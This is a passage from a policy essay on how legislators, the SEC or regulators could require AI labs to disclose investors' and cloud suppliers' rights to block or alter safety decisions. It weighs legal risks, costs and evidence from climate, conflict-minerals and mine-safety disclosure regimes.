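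In another respect, AI Lab Watch and loops ask for more than the table, which often lists only clauses where they want whole agreements. They have good reason to, because an exception in one part of an agreement can undo a promise in another, and readers of an excerpt would never know. The cover of Anthropic's registration statement says that the Trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove a majority of the directors, and readers need the full documents to learn what exceptions "generally" allows. Labs should publish governance documents whole, because these contain few trade secrets. For cloud contracts, which also contain prices and engineering details, excerpts are a reasonable compromise if a regulator has the full text and can check that the lab chose them fairly.

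AI Lab Watch suggested another compromise, in which an auditor would read the trust agreement and publish an impression of it. This would be a poor substitute for publishing a voting threshold, which takes one line. It would work better for the terms listed as confidential in the table, such as security arrangements, where readers might otherwise have only the lab's word.

AI Lab Watch also treated the secrecy as evidence, since it could not see why publishing the percentages would hurt Anthropic unless they made the Trust look weak. Anthropic eventually published the trust agreement and then raised well over $100 billion. Disclosure evidently did not scare investors away, which weakens any claim that the earlier secrecy was commercially necessary. But this doesn't prove that the old terms were bad, since Anthropic had changed its structure by then.

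Not For Private Gain, the group that monitors OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general, comes closer to asking for disclosure of events, because it wants OpenAI to report how its safety committee has used its powers. The test would also require disclosure of whether an investor or supplier tried to prevent, delay or penalise the committee's decisions. A report that the committee had twice delayed a model would be more reassuring if it also stated that no partner had objected, or that one had objected and been overruled.

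Fried and Reiter focus more on designing safety bodies than on disclosure, and they start from the investors' point of view. They prefer Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's because, when they wrote, a large enough majority of investors could end the Trust. Someone worried about investors' power over the Trust would call the same right a defect. Both sides need to know what majority is required and who counts towards it, so a rule can require labs to publish this without settling which side is right. Those details can also change. On Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, the founders and employees can now overrule the Trust together, which makes it much less clear that outside investors still provide the check Fried and Reiter had in mind.

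## Four ways to require disclosure, and the objections to each

A table of terms is useful only if the terms are disclosed, which could happen in four ways. The SEC could add the table to its filing rules. A legislature could require it in AI law, which could cover labs that have never sold shares to the public. A regulator could collect the full contracts in confidence and publish summaries. Labs could also publish the terms without a legal duty, either voluntarily or because an official, investor or customer with leverage insists.

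Existing law supplies some of the entries below. The 15-day deadline and the idea that both parties should file are suggestions.

| | SEC item or staff guidance | Duty in AI law | Confidential filing, public summary | Voluntary or negotiated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Labs that have listed or are about to | Every developer above a size threshold | The lab and the holder of the right | Labs that agree to |
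| What triggers an update | Each periodic report, plus a current report within four business days of a new or changed right | Any change, within 15 days | Signing, changing, using, waiving or threatening to use a right | Whatever the lab promised |
| Who checks | SEC staff, and later shareholders' lawyers | An attorney general or specialist office | A regulator with the full contracts | An auditor or the other party, if anyone |
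| Penalty | SEC fines and shareholder lawsuits | Civil fines, now at most $1 million per violation in California | Fines, and possibly loss of the undisclosed right | Usually none unless the lab lies |
| Who escapes | Private labs and their investors | Labs below the threshold; investors, who file nothing | Labs outside the statute | Any lab or investor that declines |

### An SEC item, and how long it might last

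A new item in Regulation S-K could require disclosure of every right that could change a safety decision, whoever holds it and whichever contract contains it. That would close the two largest gaps in the current rules, which mostly leave out investors without votes and let companies treat cloud contracts as ordinary business. SEC staff could do part of this sooner through guidance, for example by stating that a cloud contract is no longer ordinary business once it lets a supplier release or block a model. Guidance needs no public comment period, but it doesn't bind courts, and later staff can withdraw it, as they did in February 2025 with the November 2021 guidance on shareholder proposals.

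The SEC's mandate is to protect investors, and its current leaders read that mandate narrowly. Its *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) argues that the agency should require only information material to investors, and rejects disclosure "desired by some political interests for the purpose of influencing business practices". An investor veto that slightly raises a lab's value would probably not count as material, however many people it endangered.

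The SEC also argues that new disclosures must resemble the items Congress listed in the securities statutes. If courts agree, any requirement not closely tied to that list or to financial information will be at risk, according to *SEC Climate Rescission* (2026), an analysis by Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP).

Investors' control rights fit the list in Schedule A of the Securities Act of 1933 better than greenhouse gases did. The list already includes anyone who owns more than 10 percent of any class of stock, voting or nonvoting, and the parties to, and general effect of, every material contract outside the ordinary course of business. Amazon and Google each own more than 10 percent of Anthropic's nonvoting class. A disclosure item limited to large investors and unusual contracts would therefore be defensible even on the SEC's reading, but it would be harder to defend one that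 covered a parity clause in a routine cloud contract.

The climate rule shows that a disclosure requirement may not last. The SEC proposed the rule in March 2022 and adopted it two years later by three votes to two. Opponents sued, and within a month the SEC suspended it until the courts decided the case. In March 2025, under new leadership, the agency stopped defending the rule. The appeals court put the case on hold that September, and in May 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding the rule. No company ever had to file a report under it. DLA Piper's *SEC published a proposal to formally rescind its landmark 2024 climate-related disclosure* (2026) explains that the court could dismiss the case as moot if the SEC finishes the rescission first, which would leave the limits of the SEC's authority unsettled.

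Conflict-minerals reporting has lasted longer because Congress ordered it. The SEC could not repeal the statute, although in April 2017 its staff announced that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that skipped the most demanding checks. An SEC disclosure rule for labs would be much more likely to last if Congress required it.

Another objection is that disclosure discourages companies from listing. Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) places the proposed rescission of the climate rules within the agency's "Make IPOs Great Again" agenda. If a new disclosure item kept a lab private, the public would have less information than before. This seems unlikely for a frontier lab. Anthropic raised well over $100 billion when it listed, while the invented veto from the earlier example is worth about $60 million a year. Few boards would give up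 that much capital to hide such a veto. A partner that values secrecy might still press a lab to stay private, but it would have no reason to if the duty applied equally to private labs.

### Writing the duty into AI law

California and New York could require the table as part of the safety frameworks that their laws already make large developers publish. OpenAI would then have to complete it whether or not it listed its shares in 2027. The legislatures could also say that the requirement is meant to protect people exposed to the models, without having to justify it as information mainly for shareholders.

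A size threshold based on computing power could miss a lab that builds a leading model with less of it, so the law should also cover labs above a certain revenue. A lab inside a larger group should report on its own contracts, even if they are immaterial to the parent company. Investors and suppliers would not have to report, so a restriction that an investor has accepted from someone else could go undisclosed if the lab doesn't know about it.

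California's present penalties are too low to make labs disclose. If the state had a one-in-four chance of finding a hidden veto worth $60 million a year, the fine would have to exceed $240 million before a lab that cared only about money would disclose it. Once the directors have voted to postpone a model, the veto is worth $600 million, and the fine would have to exceed $2.4 billion. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a general-purpose model provider's worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the maximum would be about $2 billion.

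A legislature could also make an undisclosed control right unenforceable. Britain does something similar with company loans. A lender that takes security over a company's assets generally has 21 days to register it, and an unregistered security is void against the company's other creditors if the company fails. Lenders therefore make sure someone files. An investor that stood to lose its veto would have the same incentive, and the state would not need to prove intent or calculate harm. For contracts signed before the law, a filing duty with a grace period would be safer than cancelling rights retroactively.

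Critics of disclosure rules also expect labs to respond with boilerplate. They are right about duties to "describe governance" or "discuss risks", which a lawyer can satisfy by writing that investors' interests may differ. Labs would find it harder to be vague if they had to state who holds a right and what triggers it. A lab whose investors hold no such right would have to write "none", and if that were false, it would be much easier to prosecute than a vague paragraph.

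State laws also face political risk. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, and xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act in April 2026 (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress could override them.

### What a government can make a lab say

A lab ordered to publish its investors' rights would probably invoke the First Amendment. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) involved a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fee if they lost, but did not warn them that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state can require sellers to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

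Other compelled commercial speech generally faces intermediate scrutiny. The Harvard Law Review's comment *National Ass'n of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2016) explains that the government must prove a substantial interest, and the rule must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to compelled noncommercial speech, and few laws survive it.

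The conflict-minerals case narrowed the easiest of these routes. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit limited *Zauderer* to advertising and labels at the point of sale. By two votes to one, it again struck down the required "not found to be DRC conflict free" label. The rule's other requirements survived, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *DC Circuit Reaffirms that Disclosure Requirement Violates First Amendment*, so companies could still be required to investigate their minerals and report what they found.

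The Supreme Court set another limit in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice was about the state's services and the subject was controversial. It also rejected a separate notice for unlicensed centres, partly because California had not shown that the notice would solve a real problem. A lab's statement of who can block its releases would concern the lab's own affairs, but a state requiring one would still need evidence that secrecy causes a problem.

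Courts have recently ruled both for and against technology companies that challenged disclosure laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a requirement for social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because it thought this forced companies to take positions on contested questions. In March 2026 a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend a California law that makes AI developers post a summary of their training data. Loring (2026) cautions that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional. xAI has appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute has filed a brief arguing that courts should be less strict when reviewing laws that make companies publish accurate facts about their products.

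The most useful ruling for control rights is the Ninth Circuit's November 9, 2026 decision on two California climate laws. SB 253 requires large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires reports on climate-related financial risk. SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). The court let California require reports on companies' own emissions and the energy they buy. It held that the state probably could not require the financial risk reports or reports on emissions by suppliers and customers.

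WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the reports the court allowed were factual, concerned the company's own operations and were relevant to investors. The court also rejected the argument that California should have covered only listed companies, which would help defend a law aimed at private labs. The risk reports it blocked required predictions and value judgements. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) adds that other companies held the data on suppliers' emissions, so reports of those emissions might not be accurate.

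These distinctions separate some entries in the table of terms from others:

| Statement a law might require | Closest precedent | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| "Investor A can block any postponement longer than a month" | A company's own emissions | Lawful |
| "A six-month postponement would make us miss Investor B's revenue target" | Climate-risk reports | Doubtful, because it is a prediction |
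| "Investor A has an agreement with its own lender that restricts its vote" | Suppliers' emissions | Doubtful, because the lab may not know |
| "Our safety governance is not independent" | The conflict-minerals label | Unlawful |

The problem in the second row applies to the proposed summary of milestone funding, because that summary depends on the lab's forecast. A law could avoid this problem by requiring the lab to publish the amount at risk and the test date, and to send a regulator the target and any forecast the lab already has.

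A lab could also argue that an investor's right to an early copy of a model has little to do with buying shares, so a statement about it is not commercial speech. The state would answer that customers and investors both rely on the lab's control over its product, but it would need good evidence for this. In the climate case, California also argued that it was preventing misleading claims, and the court found too little evidence of them. A legislature that wants to justify a disclosure law by citing half-truths about safety boards should first collect actual examples, perhaps by subpoenaing contracts.

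All of this is provisional because the November ruling decided only who was likely to win. The lower court still has to decide whether SB 253 can stand without the part on suppliers. A legislature can reduce the risk of losing a whole disclosure law for labs by making each row of the table a separate duty, with a clause preserving the rest if a court strikes one down.

### Confidential contracts and a public summary

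Since 2012, large American banks have given federal regulators plans for how they could fail without bringing down the financial system. Each plan has a public part and a confidential one. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly told five of the largest banks that their plans were not credible, which would have been hard to show from the public parts alone.

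A regulator of AI labs could require complete contracts from both the lab and the holder of each right, then compare them. Anthropic and its partners named each other in only four of 18 relationships in their SEC filings, so the comparison would probably reveal omissions. The regulator could also write or at least approve the public summary, making it harder for a lab to omit the decisive exception.

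This design best answers the objection that partners lose their bargaining secrets. Prices, discounts and exact targets would stay in the confidential part. A cloud company that sees its rival getting new models on the day of release will still probably demand the same, and the lab may end up with three parity clauses instead of one. But publicity would also help labs bargain for safety exceptions. A lab could point out that one partner had agreed to stop selling a withdrawn model and ask the others to do the same.

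Drug makers have tested the trade-secret argument in court. Oregon requires them to report pricing information to a state department, and their trade association claimed that this violated its members' free speech and property rights. In *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ruled for Oregon on both claims. It treated the reports as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. A state can therefore still face a First Amendment challenge when companies report to it rather than to the public, though it may find the challenge easier to defeat.

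The weakness of this approach is that it depends on one regulator. The British merger authority read the contracts between Microsoft and OpenAI but, at the companies' request, deleted much of what outsiders most needed. A regulator may also come to rely on the labs for expertise, or lack staff who can tell a routine release clause from an important one. A statute could limit these problems by fixing the contents of the summary and allowing deletions only for prices, personal data and security details. It should also let the regulator publish a term over a company's objection, after giving the company time to go to court.

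### Waiting for labs to volunteer

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 why disclosure can work without a law requiring it. Suppose labs can prove at no cost what their contracts contain, and readers know that they can. The lab with the most reassuring terms publishes them. Readers then assume that the silent labs are worse than average, so the next-best lab publishes too. This continues until only the worst lab has any reason to stay silent.

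AI labs do not meet the conditions under which voluntary disclosure works. A partner's confidentiality clause can stop a lab from publishing good terms, so a lab's silence is weak evidence that its terms are bad. Readers often don't know that a type of right exists, and most customers would not switch models over a parity clause. The SEC makes a similar argument for voluntary disclosure in its climate proposal, where it expects companies to keep giving investors the information they demand. Investors might demand to see the terms that affect a lab's value, but people who live near a power station that a misused model could disable have nothing to bargain with.

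Someone with leverage over a lab can sometimes negotiate disclosure on the public's behalf. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured lasting, binding promises from OpenAI when it needed their cooperation, and they could ask for a list of outside investors' rights the next time it does. A government buying AI services could make providing the list a condition of the contract. The auditors promised under the White House accord could also help, if the standards due in January 2027 cover investors' contracts and allow publication.

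Shareholders have much less leverage. They have often used annual-meeting proposals to obtain reports on environmental and social subjects, but the SEC has moved to scrap its rules on such proposals (Beyoud, 2026, *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*). At Anthropic, the founders can defeat almost any proposal anyway.

Voluntary publication costs little and carries almost no legal risk. But unless a lab has made a binding promise to continue, it can stop whenever its terms become embarrassing. A cautious lawyer may also advise against publishing voluntarily, since securities law treats silence more leniently than half-truths.

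### Evidence from mines and power plants

No one has measured what happens when AI labs have to disclose investors' rights. The closest evidence on safety comes from mining. The 2010 statute that created conflict-minerals reporting also required SEC-registered mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports. Those records were already on a government website, so the requirement only made public information more prominent. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) studies the effect of that change by comparing mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other mines, before and after it.

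Safety citations at the affected mines fell by about 11 percent relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13 percent. Woody reports in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that the sample was 151 registered mine owners and that productivity also fell. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that a company lost an average of 0.39 percent of its value when it reported an order to clear a mine because of imminent danger.

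The result supports gathering Anthropic's scattered terms into one table, even if each is already public. It is weaker evidence that disclosure would lead to safer decisions. Investors disliked danger orders, which can close a mine, but a veto over safety delays might raise a lab's share price. Mine injuries are also common enough to count, while a disaster caused by an AI model might happen once or never. Researchers would therefore have to measure something else, such as how often labs postpone releases or negotiate safety exceptions.

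Emissions reporting had a similar effect on power plants, though companies could partly avoid it. Since 2010 American facilities that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year have had to report their emissions, which the government publishes. Yang, Muller and Liang, in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, compared plants above and below the threshold and found that reporting plants cut their emission rates by 7 percent. Companies that owned both kinds also shifted some emissions to plants that did not have to report. An investor could similarly move a veto from a contract the lab must file to one it need not. The remedy is to require disclosure based on what a right does instead of the type of contract that contains it. The study cannot show whether this would work for promises and threats, which are much harder to measure than emissions.

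### What conflict-minerals reports achieved

The conflict-minerals rule worked much less well. Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, examined companies' first reports and found that almost 80 percent could not determine where their minerals came from. Only 1 percent could certify their products as conflict free with near certainty. The SEC had estimated that initial compliance would cost companies $3 billion to $4 billion.

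The American law may have done harm in Congo. *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016) compared infant deaths in villages near the affected mines with deaths elsewhere, before and after the law. It estimated that the law raised the probability of an infant dying near those mines by at least 143 percent, apparently because buyers avoided the region and families lost income. The Congolese government also suspended mining there for several months, so the law's own effect is hard to isolate. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office found no evidence that the SEC's rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and linked the rule to the spread of violence around small gold mines.

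Quimbee's *National Association of Manufacturers v. Securities and Exchange Commission* describes conflicting testimony at congressional hearings, including claims that unemployed miners had joined rebel groups. Such testimony is weaker evidence than a comparison between villages, but it is consistent with the same explanation.

Compliance would cost a lab much less, since it already has its own contracts. If lawyers spent 20 hours on each of 200 agreements at $1,500 an hour, the bill would be $6 million, less than an hour of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The boycott is a stronger reason for caution. An investor that disliked publicity might give up a useful right to block risky releases, or decline to fund a cautious lab. Regulators should therefore track which rights disappear after a disclosure law takes effect, and not count every lost veto as a success.

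### What companies hide when they can redact

Research on redacted contracts is more closely related to labs' filings. In *Redacted Disclosure*, Verrecchia and Weber studied companies that had the SEC's permission to withhold terms from material contracts. They predicted that, even with the SEC's approval, redaction would make ordinary investors more wary of trading against better-informed traders, and they found signs of this in the market for the companies' shares.

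Some companies also redact to hide bad news. Bao, Kim and Su (2022), in *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, looked at how heavily investors were betting against a company when it asked to redact, after allowing for ordinary reasons for such bets. Companies facing unusually heavy bets later had worse profits and share returns, which suggests that the hidden terms were unfavourable. Companies facing light bets later performed better, which is consistent with protecting a valuable secret. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a redacted term hides bad news or a valuable secret, but a regulator with the full contract can check.

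In 2019, the SEC stopped requiring companies to get permission before redacting filings. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, found that companies then redacted more often and that insider trading after redacted filings increased further. They also found that, for filings from January 2007 to April 2019, share prices took longer to reflect information after redacted filings than after complete ones. They followed prices for 253 trading days, about a year, according to SMU's *Redacted* (2023).

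Barth, Landsman and colleagues tested whether companies made up for redactions by disclosing other information. Specific information in current reports reduced investors' uncertainty, but information about earnings did not. The findings apply particularly to research and licence contracts. A lab that redacts a release clause should therefore have to describe the clause's effect promptly, not just report its quarterly revenue.

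These studies measure harm to investors. They can show that companies use secrecy strategically and that weaker checking leads to more of it. But they would not detect a clause that endangers the public without changing the share price, so they probably understate the case for checking safety terms.

### Influence that leaves no contract

An investor that has to publish its veto might give it up and press the chief executive privately instead, so a disclosure rule could make the investor's influence harder to see. Microsoft showed that an investor can have influence without a vote when it helped to reverse the OpenAI board's decision in November 2023.

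An investor that gave up written rights for informal influence would lose protection, because a court will not enforce a hint and a new chief executive may ignore an understanding reached with the last one. An investor putting in $10 billion normally wants its protection in writing. If an investor has so much leverage that it doesn't need written rights, current law doesn't reveal its influence either, so requiring disclosure leaves the public no worse off.

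Each design can reveal a little of the pressure that written agreements don't show. An SEC item could cover unwritten understandings as well as signed agreements, and a state could protect employees who report pressure to change a safety decision. A regulator with confidential access could question both sides and ask for board minutes. It could also require the chief executive and the investor each to certify every year that they have no undisclosed arrangement over safety decisions, because people hesitate to sign false statements to the government even when they would willingly leave a subject unmentioned. Voluntary publication would reveal almost none of this pressure, because a lab that has given in to its main supplier has a strong incentive not to disclose it.

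### Ranking the designs

| Rank | Design | Coverage | Cost | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duty in AI law | Listed and private labs above the threshold | Low for labs, moderate for the state | Moderate: free speech and federal override |
| 2 | Confidential filing, public summary | The same labs, plus their investors; the public sees less | Highest, because the regulator needs expert staff | Moderate, but lower on trade secrets |
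| 3 | SEC item or guidance | Listed labs only | Low, because the filing system exists | High under the current SEC |
| 4 | Voluntary or negotiated | Unpredictable | Lowest | Very low |

The first two options are close, and one statute could combine them by publishing the short list of decisive terms and sending the rest to a regulator. If a legislature had to choose, it should choose public filing, which doesn't depend on one office's diligence because journalists, customers and rival labs can all spot a suspicious answer of "none". The main loss would be investors' own filings.

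A court ruling could be a reason to rank confidential filing above a public table. If the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny even to reports on a company's own operations, a public table would be at serious risk of being struck down. Confidential filing might have a better chance of surviving, since a state could argue that it had chosen a narrower way to supervise a dangerous industry. A well-funded regulator with a record of overruling companies' requests for secrecy would also strengthen the case for putting confidential filing first.

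The SEC item would be a stronger option if Congress overrode the state laws but told the SEC to collect these terms from every frontier lab, listed or not. The federal design would then have the widest coverage and much less legal risk. A new SEC chairman could not achieve that alone, because an item adopted by three votes to two might fail as the climate rule did. OpenAI's planned listing would help a little. With OpenAI and Anthropic both listed, an SEC item would cover the two labs that have sold the most rights to outsiders, but not the next private lab to reach the frontier.

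Voluntary publication would rank higher only if labs found it hard to refuse. The most plausible way to achieve that is for a large government customer to require it from every supplier, with an auditor who can read the contracts and publish what they contain. Until then, its main advantage is speed. Anthropic could state tomorrow whether a partner must stop selling a withdrawn Claude model, while any of the other three designs would probably take a year or more to get the same information published.
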